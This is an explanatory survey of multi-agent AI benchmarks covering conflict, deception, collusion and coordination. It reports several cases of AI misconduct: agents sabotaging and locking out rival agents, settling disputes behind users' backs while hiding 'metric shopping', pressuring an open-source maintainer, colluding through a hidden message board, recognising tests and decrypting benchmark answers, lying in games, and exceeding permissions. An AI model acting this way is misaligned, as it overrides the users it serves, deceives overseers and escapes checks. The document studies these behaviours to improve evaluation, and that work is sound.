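With Mythos 5, about 118 of the 120 runs (98%) ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce, and these runs count as truces. A benchmark should therefore record the most serious action in each run as well as the ending.

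### Truces that leave users out

In the better truces, the agents removed their hostile code, explained the conflict, apologised in notes attached to their work and asked a human to step in. This was probably the best result available, since the agents couldn't determine which language the program's owners would choose.

In other truces, the agents settled the conflict without asking anyone. In several Mythos 5 runs, they held a contest to see which language made the program run fastest. In one run, the Rust agent expected Rust to win and looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others, reminding itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost and gave up the work they had been told to do.

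*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a blog post about the experiment, objects that two of the three users lost what they had asked for through a deal they had no part in. This is a fair criticism of the scoring because, although only one language could win, the choice was the users' to make. A designer could count truces in which the agents refer the decision to a person separately from those in which they decide themselves.

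The same post describes the experiment as a stress test, because the researchers supplied both the conflicting instructions and the administrator rights that made the sabotage possible. Anthropic says behaviour in a real deployment inspired the test, but the results don't show how often such conflicts happen. The three agents in each run were copies of one model, which may have made a truce easier to reach. Agents from different companies might find it harder to agree on what is fair.

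A model that makes peace with copies of itself may still treat outsiders badly. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of a real open-source project as part of an attempted attack.

### Why capability and cooperation came apart

Anthropic suspects that successful truces depend partly on whether a model considers what the other agents are thinking. If an agent realises that its rivals have simply received different instructions, it has a reason to stop fighting. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider this possibility and kept escalating.

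But greater skill can speed up attacks as well as settlements, because a more capable model is also better at winning by force. The Mythos models often locked the other agents out before looking for a better solution. One Mythos Preview agent noted that revoking the others' access would be "potentially harmful to real colleagues", then weighed this against an endless fight that would make the program unusable.

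Anthropic concludes that cooperation doesn't automatically improve with capability. The evidence comes mostly from what happened during the runs, because the endings did improve between the oldest models and Mythos 5. If a benchmark published only the endings, progress would look steady.

Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that agents trained to stick to their own goals may fight harder, while agents trained to go along with a group may collude more easily. During a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents shared information on a hidden message board, and one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so. A designer should test the same model for both conflict and collusion, since training that reduces one could increase the other. Developers publish few tests of either kind. According to Anderson, the only multi-agent tests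 in the reports released with new models are Vending-Bench Arena and some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5.

### Noticing a source that lies

An agent can also be the victim of deception. In another Anthropic experiment, a listener agent makes 10 to 15 decisions about a world it can't see, such as which of two routes to take. It relies on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lies at a fixed rate about facts that matter to the decision. Nobody warns the listener that a scout might lie, but the scouts' reports overlap, so it can check them against each other.

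Suppose two scouts report that traffic on the bridge is moving at 50 km/h and a third reports 10 km/h. One disagreement might be an innocent mistake, but if the third scout keeps contradicting the other two, the listener should stop relying on it.

Anthropic compares the listener with two simple policies. One trusts every report. The other ignores the liar as soon as contradictions with two other scouts reveal which one it is. The useful figure is how much of the gap between them the listener closes:

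share of gap closed = (listener − trust everyone) / (learn who lies − trust everyone)

If a listener would make 60% of its decisions correctly by trusting everyone and 90% by learning who lies, then a listener that gets 81% right has closed 70% of the gap (21 of 30 percentage points). Newer models closed more of the gap. In the route task, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy as the scout lied more often, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

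This kind of liar is easy to catch. A more careful one could tell the truth until the most important decision, or lie only about things no other scout can see.

A suspicious agent could also do well here just by siding with the majority. It would then ignore the lying scout, but it would also ignore an honest colleague who alone knew the decisive fact. Anthropic's hidden-profile test, in which groups often failed to use facts that only one member knew, would expose this mistake. A designer can say that a model judges sources well only if it passes both tests.

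### A debate with only one winner

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studied whether competition alone makes agents behave badly. Four models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, were given a joint task. In an ordinary debate, the agents propose answers over several rounds and read each other's proposals. In the zero-sum version, the prompt adds that there is only one winner and that the loser will be "removed from the platform". It also tells agents that completing the task is their first priority.

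The tasks were hard search questions, research proposals and short persuasive essays. Ma and colleagues measured accuracy on the search questions and factuality on the other two tasks. To measure factuality, they had a language model check each claim against web search results and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. A language model also rated boasting, inflammatory language, attacks on opponents and flattery from 0 to 4. The over-competition score is the average of these four ratings.

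| Task | Measure | Ordinary debate | Zero-sum debate | Zero-sum with a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions | Accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Search questions | Over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Research proposals | Factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Research proposals | Over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | Factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Persuasive essays | Over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

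The zero-sum prompt had a large effect on the open-ended tasks. In the research proposals, the boasting score rose from 0.74 to 2.62 and the attack score from 0.06 to 1.59. The effect on accuracy, which fell by only four points, is much less certain. A zero-sum debate among ten models reached an accuracy of 0.23, almost the same as the ordinary debate among four.

The fair judge is another model that comments on each round's proposals without favouring anyone. It improved conduct in every task and factuality in both open-ended tasks, but accuracy on the search questions halved. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge discouraged the speculative guesses that such questions need. Conduct can improve while accuracy falls, so a benchmark has to score the two separately.

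Some of the behavior counted in the over-competition score isn't misconduct. The prompt didn't forbid boasting, and a debater who wants to win might reasonably boast. False claims are harder to defend because the agents were supposed to put the task first. The prompt also introduced a contest and a threat together, so running the contest without the threat would show which one caused the harm.

In another version, the agents voted each round for the worst proposal, and its author left the debate. This reduced over-competition about as much as the fair judge did, but the votes became more self-serving. The rating for scapegoating, or criticising an opponent to save oneself, rose from 0.08 in the first round to 0.42 in the third for essays, and from 0.04 to 0.48 for research proposals. Part of this rise may come from the change in who was voting, since Claude Opus 4 was usually eliminated first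 and Grok 4 second.

### Agent Island: voting each other out

In *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026), seven agents with anonymous names play a version of the television show *Survivor* that depends entirely on persuasion and alliances. In each of five rounds, every player picks another for a private talk and gives a speech, and then all the players vote in secret to remove someone. The last two players each make a final speech, and the five eliminated players choose the winner. A player who betrays others to reach the final must therefore ask some of them for their votes.

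Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models and gave each model a skill number. A model's chance of winning is its share of the total skill in the game:

chance of winning = own skill / sum of all seven players' skills

A player with a skill of 3 has a 3/9 = 33% chance of winning against six players with a skill of 1. GPT-5.5 had the highest estimated skill, 5.64, followed by GPT-5.2 with 3.10. GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games (45%), compared with the 14% that a player of average luck and skill would win.

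In the first round of one published game, players XTFR and ZJLW agreed not to vote against each other and to vote together against whoever gave the weakest speech. In the third round, QSZX noticed that XTFR and PXBB were using nearly identical phrases and accused them of secretly coordinating, but PXBB had openly said that the two had agreed on what to vote against. XTFR, PXBB and ZJLW then voted QSZX out, all citing the accusation as a reason. In the last elimination vote, XTFR voted against its ally ZJLW and later told the jury that this proved its independence, but PXBB won the game.

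Whether XTFR broke a promise depends on the wording of its agreements. The first covered only one round, and a later one made an exception for evasive or inconsistent behaviour. XTFR said it based its final vote on ZJLW's speech being slightly less concrete than PXBB's. A scorer who looked only at the alliance and the vote would call this betrayal, but it is also ordinary strategy in this kind of game.

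Across all games, jurors were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own developer than jurors from other developers were. The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists and too small to establish for Anthropic's. Because the names were anonymous, the cause may be that models from one developer find the same kind of speech convincing, rather than loyalty. Either way, a model's rating depends partly on who else is playing, as Murphy acknowledges. The players had nothing to gain by winning, and they might behave differently if they did.

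*SocialGym* (2026) measures how closely votes match what players say in two similar games, Survivor and Dead Last. After a player called for someone's removal, its own next vote went to that person 83% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Of the other players' votes, 65% went to that person, compared with 24% by chance. GPT-5-mini was the most persuasive, with 74% of the other players' votes following its first call against someone. Some of this apparent influence could come from players targeting someone who was already unpopular.

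A model that calls for votes for one player and then votes for another isn't always being deceptive. Strong models tended to drop their own call when it lost support and join someone else's, while weak models voted for players nobody had named.

The rate at which a model keeps promises to allies also needs a chance baseline. A player who promises not to vote against an ally and then votes at random still keeps the promise 73% of the time, because the vote usually falls on someone else. A model that kept 80% of such promises would be only (80 − 73)/(100 − 73) ≈ 26% of the way from random voting to perfect reliability.

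### Scoring conduct

It is most reliable to check what agents did before reading what they said. Before the run, the designer can list the events that would break each rule and that a program can find in the action log, such as one agent locking another's account, deleting its files or stopping its programs. In the code-migration runs, counting these events would also catch code that an agent had disguised with a harmless name. Some misconduct is visible only when the scorer compares messages with actions. In Vending-Bench Arena, for example, detecting a broken price agreement requires comparing the promise with the price the agent then charged. Scorers also need to count mistakes separately, because in MINDGAMES an opponent's invalid moves could make a player look skilled at deception.

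The transcripts help explain why an agent acted as it did, but the agent's later account of its own conduct is much weaker evidence. After each Hunger Game debate, Ma and colleagues asked the agents why they had been too competitive, once after telling them they had won and once after telling them they had lost. In the four-agent setting, o3 blamed the rules 7% of the time when told it had won and 86% of the time when told it had lost. For Grok 4, the figures were 3.5% and 87.7%. The debates were the same in both cases, so the difference came from what the agents were told about the result.

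When a language model does the judging, people should check a sample of the runs it flagged and a sample of those it didn't. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 runs for sabotage. People read 50 of the flagged runs and confirm 40, then read 100 of the others and find sabotage in 3. The estimated total is:

100 × 0.80 + 900 × 0.03 = 80 + 27 = 107 runs with sabotage

The judge caught about 80 of these, or 75%. A simple agreement rate would hide the misses, because if only 5% of runs contained sabotage, a judge that never flagged anything would agree with people 95% of the time.

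The judge that scores a benchmark, like a collusion monitor, should not be part of training, so that agents don't learn to avoid what it checks for. Anderson warns that agents might even collude to evade it.

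## Judging what a score shows

A score describes one team with one prompt, one set of tools, particular partners and a particular scoring method. Any broader conclusion requires checking whether the result would hold if these conditions changed.

### The prompt and the set-up

One way to check a ranking is to change a detail that shouldn't matter. If the models change places, the ranking partly reflects that detail. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compares models in a repeated game at ten payoff scales. Multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the best strategy unchanged, but the models cooperated more at some scales than at others. In nine of the 15 pairs of models, one tended to cooperate more at the scales where the other cooperated less, so a ranking based on a single scale would be partly arbitrary.

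Even developers get settings wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 first stated that the model did best on Vending-Bench at maximum reasoning effort, but Anthropic corrected this to high effort two days later. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the tests. A result from only one prompt and one setting is a warning sign, and so is the lack of a list of corrections.

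A low team score can also come from a hard puzzle rather than poor teamwork. Sun and colleagues checked this by giving one agent both halves of the information in the same awkward form that a pair would receive. Suppose a model scores 0.90 with the complete information, 0.83 with the two halves and 0.50 as a pair. Having to combine the halves lowers the score by 0.07, and working as a pair lowers it by another 0.33. In their experiment, working as a pair accounted for 80% to 86% of the total loss, so their tasks mainly measure teamwork.

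### Judges

If a language model does the scoring, the benchmark should report how well it agrees with people after allowing for chance. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If a judge and an expert agree on 80% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. A judge that never flags anything has a kappa of 0, however high its agreement rate.

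*LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (2025) used kappa to test whether language models could stand in for human players in a game about hunting a stag together. Llama 3.1 70B's choices agreed with experts' choices at a kappa of 0.60. Llama 3.1 8B nearly always chose the stag, whatever the situation. A judge that gives almost every run the same rating has the same problem, because its ratings barely depend on what happened in the run.

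### Too few runs

Detecting a small advantage in win rate takes hundreds of matches, and comparisons across models require enough models as well as enough runs of each. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight models in five runs each. In each run, ten copies of one model worked together for 20 rounds. Groups of o3-mini achieved 50% of what perfect play would, and groups of the more capable o3 achieved 17%. Across all eight models, the correlation between capability and performance was 0.16, and the paper concludes that capability does not predict cooperation. But with eight models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship in either direction.

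In cross-play, one bad training run also affects many pairings. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which three of eight training runs produced weak agents. If every agent plays every other, 18 of the 28 pairings include at least one of those three. Wolski and colleagues therefore use each run in only one pairing when they estimate the uncertainty.

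Readers should be suspicious of any ranking without margins of error. Repeating a study would help, but benchmarks such as MAMUBench are often too expensive to run again.

### Unfamiliar partners

A team of copies may do well because its members share habits that other agents lack. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of working with a new partner without first practising together or agreeing on a plan. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) lets the agents' designers agree beforehand on a general training method, but not on how to play a particular game.

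*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a small game to show the difficulty. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair earns 10 points if Bob is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Either player can also opt out for a small reward.

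"Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" are equally good conventions. Two players with the same one earn 10, and two players with opposite ones lose 10. If Alice thinks that Bob is equally likely to use either, the light earns 0 on average, while removing the wall earns a certain 10 − 5 = 5. Using the light is better only if the chance p that Bob shares her convention satisfies

10p − 10(1 − p) > 5, which means p > 0.75

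The agents were told that they would play with unfamiliar partners, but they often used the light anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and chose "on" to mean a cat, although it had noted there was no real reason to prefer this. GPT-5.2 played Bob and called the opposite convention natural. Gemini 3 Pro did well with a copy of itself because it always made the same choice, so self-play would have hidden the problem.

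Changing the words of the game also changed how the agents played. GPT models removed the wall more often when the light was red or blue instead of on or off. Agents that wrote programs to play the game often matched the animals to the light in alphabetical order, but that order depends on the language, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English and *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German. When told to avoid arbitrary conventions, the agents consistently removed the wall. The same instruction made them too cautious in games where the players could have formed a convention as they went along.

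Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) explains that all optimal strategies in such a game do equally well against an optimal opponent. The problem returns when each side is a team, because teammates still have to understand each other.

Mixing models doesn't always cause a collapse. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) put one Grok 3 Mini agent in Hanabi teams of o4-mini agents. These mixed teams scored between the all-o4-mini teams, which averaged 11.3, and the all-Grok 3 Mini teams, which averaged 14.9. But which model speaks first can matter. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), o3 and GPT-4.1 mini solved mazes together and scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. A benchmark should therefore test each pair in both orders.

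A benchmark should also keep the models' names out of the prompt unless it measures their effect. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) found that when agents could see labels naming each other's model family, they split into groups with the same label. The split followed the labels even when the researchers shuffled them, and it disappeared when the researchers removed the labels.

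### When newer models change the answer

Hayler and colleagues' paper appeared in November 2026. By the end of that month, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, had reported much better results with newer models. Each model had up to two hours to write a program for a cooperative game and could test it only with a copy of itself. Chirra and colleagues then paired programs from separate runs. The measure of interest is

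gap = average self-play score − average cross-play score

These are the results for one kitchen in Overcooked V2, a newer version of the cooking game:

| How the players were made | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play training | 172 | 36 | 136 |
| Fictitious Co-Play, which trains with varied partners | 22 | 1 | 21 |
| Program by GPT-5.6 Sol | 207 | 174 | 33 |
| Program by Claude Opus 5 | 198 | 197 | 1 |
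| Program by GPT-6 Astra | 198 | 191 | 7 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 | 196 | 4 |

The gap needs the scores beside it. Fictitious Co-Play has a smaller gap than GPT-5.6 Sol only because its players do badly with everyone.

The improvement reflects both more capable models and the chance to revise. Hayler and colleagues had their models write each program in one attempt, while Chirra and colleagues found that repeated testing and revision seemed essential for consistently good cross-play. Weaker current models did worse even with the same opportunity to revise. But greater capability doesn't help in every game. In the cat and dog game, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

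If a table includes no current model, its conclusions may be out of date. This can happen within weeks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* is dated 9 November 2026, so Fable 5.1 already had a successor when Chirra and colleagues published their results.

Pairing players from separate training runs of one method is also a mild test of how well they work with unfamiliar partners. In Hanabi, players trained with Off-Belief Learning, a method designed for zero-shot coordination, averaged 23.8 out of 25 with players from other runs but 5.2 with a bot that follows conventions used by people. Programs written by Fable 5.1 averaged 14.9 with the same bot, and 20.3 when the model had a written description of the conventions. Readers therefore need to know who the unfamiliar partners were to interpret a score. Chirra and colleagues warn against treating their results as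 evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in real settings.

### The Concordia contest

Language-model agents faced a wider range of strangers in the Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. Smith and colleagues published the results at NeurIPS 2025. In the contest's mixed-motive scenes, friends choose a pub, merchants haggle, workers decide whether to strike, villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show play a series of small games. A program called the game master describes what happens after each action.

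Twenty-five teams submitted agents. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, and the teams could change only the code around it, such as its memory and prompts. They developed their agents on public scenes, and the organisers tested them on 14 hidden ones. In resident mode, copies of the agent under test formed the majority and met a few outsiders. In visitor mode, the agent was in the minority and had to fit in with other players' customs. The best agents then met each other in a final round.

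The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline agent. Before the contest, the organisers had labelled each scene with the skills it seemed to need. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenes labelled as needing persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. There were 14 scenes, and many needed several of these skills, so it is hard to tell which skill accounts for the lower scores.

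A language model also rated the agents for traits such as fairness and empathy, and agents with higher ratings tended to score higher. This doesn't validate the ratings, because the judging model may rate an agent as fairer after reading how well its negotiations went. The contest is now most useful as a design to copy, because its scores come from a small model from 2024. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this model sometimes failed to produce a meaningful answer.

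### Public tasks and recognised tests

Several contestants reported much higher scores on the public scenes than on the hidden ones. Such a gap suggests that a system has learned particular tasks instead of a general skill. A language model can also score higher on public tasks if its training data included them, even if the designer did not tune it for the benchmark.

Chirra and colleagues checked for prior knowledge of Overcooked V2 by asking the models about it. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens, yet its programs had better cross-play than every earlier method. Both Claude models named all six, but none of the four models could reproduce a kitchen's layout exactly. The researchers then built two new kitchens, and the programs still did well. These results are stronger evidence than the models' answers, since a model may use knowledge it can't recite.

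Agents with internet access can also find leaked answers during the test. After improving its detection of these cases, Anthropic flagged 11 more solutions by a multi-agent version of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark. It blocked the leaks and reran those problems. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct, and the overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

A model may also realise that it is taking a test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that this happened in two of 1,266 BrowseComp tasks, where the model identified the benchmark and decrypted its answers. Two tasks hardly affect an average score, but recognition matters more in tests of conduct. An agent that believes the people it deals with aren't real may behave worse than it would at work, while one that expects a safety test may behave better.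 Mentions of a test in the agent's reasoning are a sign of recognition, but their absence doesn't rule it out.

### From games to deployment

Some of the behaviour seen in games has also appeared outside them, which is one argument for taking games seriously. According to Anderson, there were two incidents in 2026 in which agents coordinated in ways their developers had not intended, although both began in cybersecurity tests rather than ordinary use.

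Hayler and colleagues make the more limited argument that success in simple games is necessary but not sufficient for real coordination, so failure is more informative than success. They compare one game, in which two players must decide who goes first through a narrow tunnel, to a 2024 case in which two Waymo cars failed to coordinate. Agents made the same mistaken assumptions about shared conventions in a small version of Hanabi as in the cat and dog game.

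The main argument against transfer is that games can reward conduct that real settings punish. In Vending-Bench Arena, for example, agents profited from lies and cartels without any penalty. Suppose a lie earns an agent $100. In the game, the agent keeps the full amount. In a real business, a 10% chance of a $2,000 fine would turn that gain into an average loss of $100 (100 − 0.1 × 2,000 = −100). An agent that maximizes only profit would therefore lie in the game but stay honest in the business, and the game would overstate the danger of it lying in real use.

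This reply works only if the agent notices the difference and someone detects and punishes lies. Anderson worries that competitive training could make exploitative behaviour a habit. A game can show that an agent will commit some kinds of misconduct under certain conditions. Estimating how often it would do so at work requires tests that resemble that work. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* describes one such test, in which OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra triggered about half as many serious warnings of misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

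### Multi-agent tests in system cards

In an August 2026 count for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson found almost no evidence about groups of agents in developers' system cards, where a company choosing a model might expect to see it.

Anderson slightly understates what the cards contained, because the earlier card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes BrowseComp scores of 86.57% for the multi-agent version and 83.73% for the best single agent. But that test measures whether several agents find more answers than one. Anderson's main point still holds because the test doesn't cover conflict or collusion.

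Developers have since responded to the year's incidents, but the changes they have highlighted mostly concern single models. OpenAI built a new test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when facing a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cited the incidents in raising its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", but this did not add a test of groups. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the November card, Mowshowitz (2026) covers its sections on malicious influence campaigns and on prompt injection, the use of hostile text to try to take control of an agent. Both threaten single agents as much as groups.

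OpenAI's 0% is encouraging for an agent that works alone. But Anderson argues that a group can lack safety properties that each of its members has. Testing that would require giving several copies of GPT-6 Astra the same impossible task and a way to communicate.
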